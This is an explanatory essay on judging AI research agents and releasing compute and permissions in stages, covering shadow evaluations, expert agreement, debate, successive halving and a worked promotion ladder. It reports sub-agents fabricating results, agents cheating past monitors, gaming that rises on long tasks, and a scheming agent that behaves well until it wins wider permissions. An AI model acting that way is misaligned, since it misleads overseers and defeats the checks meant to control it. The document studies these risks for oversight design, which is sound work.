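When there is no known answer to check a result against, people who have already spent months on the same question can judge it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from what it was built to handle.

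The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU credit, and could search the web and ask AI reviewers for criticism. They did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored one paper 2 (reject) and the other 1 (strong reject) on a six-point scale. They objected to badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and dense writing.

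Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures:

- **Poor judgement of the standard required.** The agents rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
- **Little backtracking.** One agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then kept to a negative result although 110 hours remained.
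- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- **Forgotten instructions.** Both papers broke the page limit, and one agent settled on a method after five hours although it had planned 42 hours of exploration.

The agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human authors. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' review system never recommended acceptance. However, it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. Since the two papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers could have recognised a good one.

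The agents' failures were not dishonest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught them each time. These findings go against the fear that agents will produce convincing but false research, but they only cover papers that nobody found convincing.

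The study is small, covering only two questions with two pilot runs, two main runs and a repeat of one question on GPT-5.6 Sol. The repeat produced most of the same failures, though this agent overspent instead of underspending and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They could not test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

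The graders also had already worked out an answer, which a laboratory doesn't have when it faces a new question. A shadow evaluation can therefore measure how good an agent is at open-ended research, but it can't check the agent's answer to a question that no one has studied.

### How far experts agree

If nobody knows the answer, a laboratory might use expert opinion as the standard. The *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some idea of how reliable that would be. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in the other pair.

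| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|--|--|--|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it helped identify some judgements, a minority, that other people shared. The 68% comes from 65 of the 353 comparisons.

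For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the first researcher's ranking 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

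Agreement is not the same as accuracy. If two experts each pick the better proposal with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

because they are either both right or both wrong. Agreement of 53% would then mean that each is right about 62% of the time, and 68% would mean about 80%. But experts who share a mistaken belief can agree often and still be wrong. The formula would then overstate their accuracy, for the same reason that ten studies with one assumption look stronger than they are.

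Some of the disagreement is avoidable. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to trace 17% of it to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. Experiments could sometimes settle another 23%, which came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. No experiment can settle a further 21%, which came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

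The best model, Fable 5, matched the benchmark's preferences 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 did no better than chance. A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human experts on the tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn scored by results. The later model may have better judgement, models may be weak at judging research without feedback, or the experts' preferences may be a poor guide to which research succeeds. The two benchmarks can't separate these explanations, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks because they were easy to verify, and nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE.

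A laboratory can therefore use expert opinion as a standard in clear cases, but it is close to useless in ordinary ones. An agent trained to match one expert's choice between two typical proposals would mostly learn noise. Asking several experts, recording how confident they are and asking them only about their own specialities would all help. But a benchmark that keeps only the clear cases can't show how an agent handles the rest.

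### Checking a claim indirectly

A laboratory can break a claim into parts and check each one. People might not be able to judge a whole safety report, but they could judge whether one experiment had a proper control group. This helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but some may not be. For example, people assessing the scheming report would have to judge how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much larger one, and experts may disagree about that too.

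Carlsmith doubts that this method can bridge every gap in expertise. A large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, however small the pieces of the task. Errors also accumulate across the parts. If a checker wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, the checker will object to at least one step in about 40% of sound ten-step arguments. Even when people judge every part correctly, they still have to combine the parts, which brings back the problem of shared assumptions.

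In debate, one AI system defends a claim and another attacks it until they reach the single disagreement that matters most, in a form a person can judge. In the worked example, the attacker might point out that all ten experiments rest on one assumption, and the judge could then ask for a different kind of experiment.

But if both debaters run on the same model, both may miss the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate suits deductive arguments, where one false step defeats the conclusion. A safety estimate combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and existing forms of debate have no good way to weigh pieces that depend on one another. Even after the attacker exposes the assumption, the judge still has to decide whether it has a 1% or a 10% chance of being false.

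A third approach is to test agents on similar questions whose answers someone already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist can't, and seeing which kind of help brings the non-specialists closest to the specialist's verdict. They also suggest using research that people finished after the agent's training data ended, or planting errors in a collection of papers and measuring how many the reviewers find.

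These tests are the most useful of the three approaches because they produce real error rates. But the rates apply only to questions like the ones tested. An agent that makes no serious mistakes on 50 such questions could still make them on up to about 6% of such questions, at 95% confidence. Its error rate on questions without known answers could be higher. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests very well, but if those tests don't measure honesty, it may be no better at designing one that does.

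### Why reasons may not help

Looking at the process can help when nobody can see the outcome. Ought's case for supervising process was strongest there, which might seem a reason to return to prior justification. A record of honest work on checkable tasks, or tools that reveal what a model is computing, would give the laboratory some grounds for trust even if it didn't understand the report.

An argument from the agent can be as hard to check as the result. In conceptual research, the result is itself an argument, so asking for reasons only produces more argument to check. If reviewers are systematically wrong about which evidence matters, they will misjudge a proposal as well as a finished report. A program can check a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read, but no such program exists for a report on whether a model is scheming.

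The agent may not know much more about its proposal than an outsider does. *rTaste* (2026) tested agents that proposed early-stage experiments and forecast the results. The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but not measurably more accurate than forecasts by the same model acting as a judge, despite the reading and searching the agents had done.

A reason is useful when it is easier to check than the conclusion it supports. For example, the claim that a method detects hidden goals is hard to check, but it is easy to test whether the method picks out three models that were secretly trained to have hidden goals, because another team can prepare the models and run the test. Passing wouldn't prove that the method works on goals that arise naturally, but failing would be strong evidence against it.

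The laboratory could also ask the agent to list the assumptions each study's conclusion depends on. A reader persuaded by all ten scheming studies might not notice that they rely on the same theory, but ten short lists would make the overlap obvious. An agent from another developer could look for missing assumptions. Some may still go unnoticed, so the laboratory should allow for an unidentified flaw shared by all the studies. If it puts the chance of such a flaw at 5%, then starting from even odds, no number of favourable studies can raise the odds of safety above 20 to 1.

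## How should compute and autonomy be released in stages?

A laboratory that is unsure of its agent's judgement can limit how much it risks on that judgement at one time. It can run a small version of the 500 GPU-hour experiment first and decide about the rest when the results come in. This decision point is a stage gate, where further compute or permissions depend on evidence from the work so far.

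If success is worth 5,000 GPU-hours, as before, the full 500 GPU-hour run is worthwhile only above a 10% chance of success. Suppose a pilot comes first that uses 50 GPU-hours and passes 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. If the idea has a 5% chance of being good, the pilot leads to a full run 13.5% of the time, so the expected compute is 50 + 0.135 × 500, or about 118 GPU-hours. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.8 × 5,000, or 200 GPU-hours. With the pilot, the test is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 2.7%. An agent with only a loose analogy and a few similar runs could therefore easily justify the pilot, even though it might not justify going straight to the full run.

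### Gates in medicine and venture capital

Drug developers first test a new drug on a few dozen people, mainly to see whether it is safe and at what dose. If it is, they look for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and then compare it with the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands. Before the first test, they need little evidence that the drug will work, but they need evidence from animals that it is unlikely to injure the volunteers.

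These gates sometimes let harmful drugs through. In 2006 a London trial gave six healthy men a drug called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in monkeys. All six suffered organ failure. Staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, too quickly to see how the first man reacted before dosing the others. Small stages limit harm only if someone waits for the result of one before starting the next. Large trials can also miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 patients will have it.

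Venture capitalists release money in rounds for a different reason. Founders know more about their company than investors do and may spend the money badly. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors monitored firms more often in industries that spent heavily on research and had few tangible assets, such as buildings or machines. A research agent's spending on compute is an extreme case, because nobody can resell used GPU-hours.

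Frequent gates interrupt a laboratory's work, because someone has to check the results at each one. Roth (2018), in *Flexibility Versus Agency*, models a similar tradeoff for a company that can raise more of its money at the start. Doing so makes the project cheaper to run, but it gives the founders more room to misuse the money and the investors less chance to wait for news.

### Successive halving

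Gates are most useful when many ideas compete for the same compute. Suppose a laboratory has 64 ideas that each need 64 GPU-hours for a full run. It gives every idea one GPU-hour, keeps the best quarter, quadruples the time for each remaining idea, and repeats.

| Round | Ideas | GPU-hours for each | GPU-hours in the round |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
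| 4 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

The total is 256 GPU-hours, compared with 4,096 for running every idea at full length. If the surviving runs can continue from where they stopped instead of starting again, the total falls to 208.

This procedure is called successive halving because the original version keeps half of the candidates each time. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to choosing a model's training settings. Their analysis depends on how quickly each run approaches its final score. Suppose two methods will end with error rates of 10% and 14%. Once each run is less than two points from its final value, the better method must be ahead, and the laboratory can drop the other. The laboratory can therefore reject very bad ideas with little compute and keep long runs for close rivals.

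Nobody knows in advance how quickly a run will approach its final score. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that no early result can therefore rule out that a discarded candidate would have been the best.

### Ideas that start slowly

In *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, Chavarro Polania (2026) compared 12 configurations for training a small language model on two machines. After five minutes, the configuration that eventually won ranked 10th on one machine and 8th on the other, so keeping only the best quarter would have eliminated it on both. It ranked first in all four combinations of machine and random seed after an hour, and again after 12 hours.

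The winner was the largest of the models that reached the final stage, and large models process less text in a given time. In a two-minute trial it processed 20 million tokens, while a much smaller model processed 82 million. The winner survived the early rounds because Chavarro Polania had decided beforehand to keep it as a reference after it did well in an earlier study. The stages used different seeds, so chance may explain some of the change in rank. Nobody ran the rejected configurations for 12 hours, so one of them might have beaten the winner.

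*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) reduces this risk by running several versions of successive halving, called brackets, that make the first cut at different times. If each idea can use at most 64 GPU-hours and each cut keeps a quarter of the ideas, Hyperband runs four brackets.

| Ideas at the start | GPU-hours for each before the first cut | Ideas left after each cut | Total GPU-hours |
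|--|--|--|--|
| 64 | 1 | 16, 4, 1 | 256 |
| 22 | 4 | 5, 1 | 232 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | 256 |
| 4 | 64 (no cut) | – | 256 |

Testing 98 ideas takes the laboratory 1,000 GPU-hours, about four times as many as the first bracket alone. The extra compute is good protection if many of the good ideas start slowly, because the brackets that compare ideas later will probably contain some of them. It does much less for a single unusual idea, because only 12 of the 98 ideas get at least 16 GPU-hours before anyone compares them.

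On three image-recognition datasets, Li and colleagues found Hyperband more than 20 times faster than random search at finding good settings. On two of the three, repeating only the most aggressive bracket worked much better than full Hyperband, so the other brackets were unnecessary there. In another test, on handwritten digits, an intermediate bracket worked best. A laboratory can therefore skip some brackets if it knows how early its good ideas can usually be distinguished from bad ones, but it needs records of full-length runs to know this.

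### How research agents use gates

Companies already develop language models in roughly this way. In a talk about the 2015 paper, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) say they were told that developers train several small models, enlarge the best, and then enlarge the best of those.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovered, Not Designed*, measured the effect of gates on automated research at Meta. GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the design and training of a language model with 185 million parameters. With gates, five searches tested changes on 2% or 5% of the training data. A successful change then had to help in at least two of the other four searches, and after that on two further sets of about 10% each, before it got a full training run. Without gates, every proposal went straight to full training.

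The two versions used the same total GPU compute. With gates, 13 of 39 full runs improved accuracy by at least 1% relative to the original model, compared with none of 70 without gates. For a model that also processes images, 57 of 61 full runs succeeded with gates and 12 of 100 without. Because early runs used little compute, each gated search could run 100 rounds of proposals, compared with 14 or 20 without gates, which gave it more chances to learn. The gated searches also shared their results with one another, so the gates may not account for the whole difference.

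Passing the small tests did not guarantee success at a larger scale. One video-recommendation design improved results by 10.7% on a small dataset but worsened them by 0.8% on a larger one. Only two of the 12 reinforcement-learning designs that reached the larger test succeeded.

Other systems put the gates in different places. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), four agents start from nothing and the best one leads. After using 33% of the compute budget, and again at 66%, it splits into several branches, and only the best continues. *Praxist* (2026) describes a system of 12 agents that promotes the top four results in each generation and allows each experiment six GPU-hours. The method in *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) tests new agent designs against the current one on the same tasks and never eliminates the current one, so a run of lucky scores can't remove a design that already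 works.

A gate can also be gradual. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeScientist*, describe an agent that chooses between lines of research at random, with weights that depend on past results and on how much of its budget is left. A line with average score *Q* gets the weight

*Q*^(1/*r*)

where *r* is the fraction of the budget remaining and the exponent stops rising at 10. Suppose one line has scored 0.8 and another 0.6. With the whole budget left, the agent picks the better line 57% of the time. With a quarter left it does so 76% of the time, and with a tenth left 95%. The weaker line keeps some chance until the end, so a slow starter can recover.

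On 12 AI research tasks, this agent earned a 10.3% higher average reward than AutoResearch with 50.6% fewer attempts. AutoResearch is a simpler agent that always continues from its best result so far. Yu and colleagues limited how much text the agents could read and write, not their GPU time, so the result doesn't directly show how many GPU-hours the method would save.

### Why permissions need different evidence

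A compute gate limits the possible loss to the compute it releases, so an agent given 50 GPU-hours can waste at most 50. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for research agents, every service checks the agent's remaining budget before doing any work, and training runs stop when the budget is gone.

Permissions have no such limit, because an agent with internet access could do serious harm with almost no compute. Several replicated discoveries would be good evidence that the agent deserves a larger budget, but weak evidence that it will follow the rules. To judge that, the laboratory needs to know how often the agent breaks them.

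If an agent breaks them in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives *p* close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The monitor in Anthropic's August study found cheating in 2.4% of attempts. The table shows how often an agent that cheats at that rate would pass gates of different lengths.

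| Clean runs required | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that an agent with a 2.4% rate passes |
|--|--|--|
| 50 | 6% | 30% |
| 150 | 2% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.07% |

Letting an agent retry weakens the gate. With three attempts at the 50-run gate, the agent would pass at least once 65% of the time. A monitor that detects only half of the violations also weakens the gate, because 300 clean runs then limit the true violation rate to 2% instead of 1%. If agents share a forum or copy one another's methods, 300 runs provide less evidence than 300 independent ones would.

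Counting clean runs can't establish safety against rare disasters. To show that fewer than one run in a million causes serious damage, a laboratory would need about three million clean runs. For such harms, it has to rely on containment or on a person who approves each dangerous action.

### Why a good record may not carry over

The rule of three also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, and a promotion makes that less likely. An agent on a sealed machine can't misuse the internet, so its clean record on that machine is no evidence about what it would do online.

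Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If it breaks a rule in 1% of half-hour runs and the risk per half hour stays constant, it will break one in 55% of 40-hour runs. The risk may also grow, since SpecBench found that gaming increased as agents took more steps. Kirgis and colleagues' agents forgot some of their instructions during six-day projects, a failure that half-hour tasks would rarely expose.

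A scheming agent would have a reason to behave well until it had the permissions it wanted, so no number of clean runs at the lower level would reveal the scheming. A laboratory can get somewhat better evidence by testing the agent in a mock-up of the next level, such as a simulated internet with fake passwords left where the agent will find them. This only works if the agent can't tell the mock-up from the real thing.

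### A worked ladder

The ladder below applies these points to the laboratory with the 500 GPU-hour request. The numbers are illustrative. A run counts as clean if neither the monitor nor the people who sample its logs find cheating or a forbidden action. The grounds for demotion at each level also apply at all higher levels.

| Level | Compute per run | Permissions | Evidence required | Who decides | What triggers demotion |
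|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 10 GPU-hours | Run code on a sealed machine | Hazard review of the machine, and a description of each run | A program | Any attempt to leave the machine, which suspends the agent |
| 2 | 100 GPU-hours | Same as level 1 | Three gains at level 1 that another agent reproduced with new code and new test data | A program, with a person checking one decision in ten | Two of the last five gains fail to replicate |
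| 3 | 1,000 GPU-hours | Also read stored copies of papers and software | Three replicated gains at level 2, and 300 clean runs | A researcher from another team | One confirmed case of cheating |
| 4 | 1,000 GPU-hours | Also use the internet through a filter that logs every request | 300 clean runs in a mock-up, then 100 real requests that a person approved one by one | The security team and a senior researcher, who must agree | One attempt to get round the filter |
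| 5 | Set for each project | Also change shared code or send instructions to a physical laboratory | Hazard review of each kind of action, and six months at level 4 without demotion | A committee with no stake in the research | One irreversible action that no person approved |

The agent's full experiment trains ten models for 50 GPU-hours each. At level 1, it can train ten models for one GPU-hour each. If the new order of training examples seems to help, it can train them for ten GPU-hours each once it reaches level 2, and for the full 50 at level 3. The three stages use 610 GPU-hours if the idea passes the first two, and 10 if it fails the first. The agent never has to explain why the new order should work, but it needs successes with other ideas to reach level 3.

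Moving from level 1 to level 2 requires no minimum number of clean runs, because the agent gains compute but no new permissions. Later gates do require a minimum, and the laboratory has to meet it mostly with short runs, since 300 runs of one GPU-hour each use 300 GPU-hours, while 300 runs of 500 GPU-hours each would use 150,000. The laboratory therefore reaches level 3 with little evidence about long runs, and should have people read more of the logs from the first few long runs.

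Requiring a perfect record also makes some agents fail through bad luck. An agent that accidentally breaks a minor rule in one run out of 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing a 300-run gate. Allowing one failure in 475 runs gives the same 1% limit, and this agent would pass about 92% of the time. The laboratory could use the 475-run gate for minor violations and keep the 300-run gate for attempts to escape or deceive.

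A new model starts again at level 1, since the old record is of its predecessor's work. This need not take long, because with ten GPUs the new model could repeat 300 one-hour runs in 30 hours.

### Human checkpoints in existing systems

Some research systems have needed human approval to proceed. According to Luo and colleagues, human experts had to verify the work of the Autoscience Institute's Carl and Intology's Zochi before experiments began, before the system wrote up its results, and after the write-up.

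These three checkpoints come at fixed points in a project, whatever the system's record, whereas in the ladder a good record reduces how often people intervene in ordinary experiments. The checkpoint before experiments can also turn into merit review if the experts reject ideas they don't expect to work.

Intology later removed most of this supervision. *zochi publishes a paper* reports that a newer version worked without people except in preparing the manuscript. Staff still checked all the results and code before submitting the paper to a conference, and they answered the reviewers themselves. Intology had in effect replaced approval during the work with a check of the results at the end. But the submitted paper was about ways to make language models ignore their safety rules, and a laboratory might want a hazard review before running experiments on that subject.

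People can also use checkpoints to save effort. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* describes a system that can run from start to finish alone. For the papers submitted to reviewers, though, its developers picked the most promising work at each major stage. Those papers are therefore better evidence of what the system and its supervisors can produce together than of what the system would produce alone.

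### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies also set thresholds for research ability in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe when they will add precautions. OpenAI's revised April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

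Crossing one of these capability thresholds leads to tighter precautions, while passing a gate in the ladder, which depends on what an agent has achieved and how it has behaved, leads to more freedom. The two can conflict when an agent makes a series of important discoveries, which earn it more compute under the ladder but also suggest that it may be close to a threshold. A laboratory should therefore test for the threshold before each promotion above level 3, so that an agent's success doesn't automatically increase its permissions.

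### Quick wins, busy reviewers and competition

Gates can change which ideas agents propose as well as which ones survive. If an agent learns that only early leaders get more compute, it will stop suggesting methods that take 40 hours to show a benefit. Agents can also learn to optimise the early score, which is a proxy for the final one.

A laboratory can limit this by giving a few randomly chosen ideas a full run whatever their early scores. With 64 ideas, four such runs would add 256 GPU-hours, for a total of 512, which is still an eighth of the compute needed to run every idea in full. Four runs are unlikely to save any particular idea that starts slowly, but over many batches the laboratory would learn how often the early cut removes good ideas and whether it should come later. The laboratory could also exempt an idea if its agent predicts when it should overtake the others and names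 a sign that should appear sooner. Such an explanation would be useful because the laboratory could test part of it with little compute.

Reviewers become a bottleneck if they must approve every idea, but automatic rounds can shorten the list first. If these rounds reduced each batch of 64 to one finalist, reviewers would have about 25 of the August study's 1,601 methods to review. Reviewers would still have to approve individual requests at level 4, and someone who has approved 90 harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. The security team could measure this by adding fake dangerous requests and counting how many the reviewer approves.

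Competition is harder to deal with, because the people who set the criteria can also relax them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly, but its precautions still depend partly on whether any competitor is less careful.

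Relaxing a promotion requirement can greatly increase risk while saving little compute. Cutting the level 3 requirement from 300 clean runs to 150 would save 150 GPU-hours if each run took one hour. It would also raise the chance of promoting an agent that cheats 2.4% of the time from 0.07% to 2.6%, almost 40 times as high.

Preregistering the criteria makes such changes easier to spot. Chavarro Polania set a rule in advance that one alternative must stay within 0.010 of the leader's score on every machine and seed. The alternative finished 0.019 behind on average, so it failed, but it would have passed a rule that allowed an average gap of 0.020. Anyone who wanted to continue that work could have argued for 0.020 afterwards. A laboratory can publish its criteria and let only people who don't benefit from faster promotion change them. But if every competitor is relaxing its own rules, those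 people will be under pressure too, and only an outside regulator or an agreement between companies could remove that pressure.
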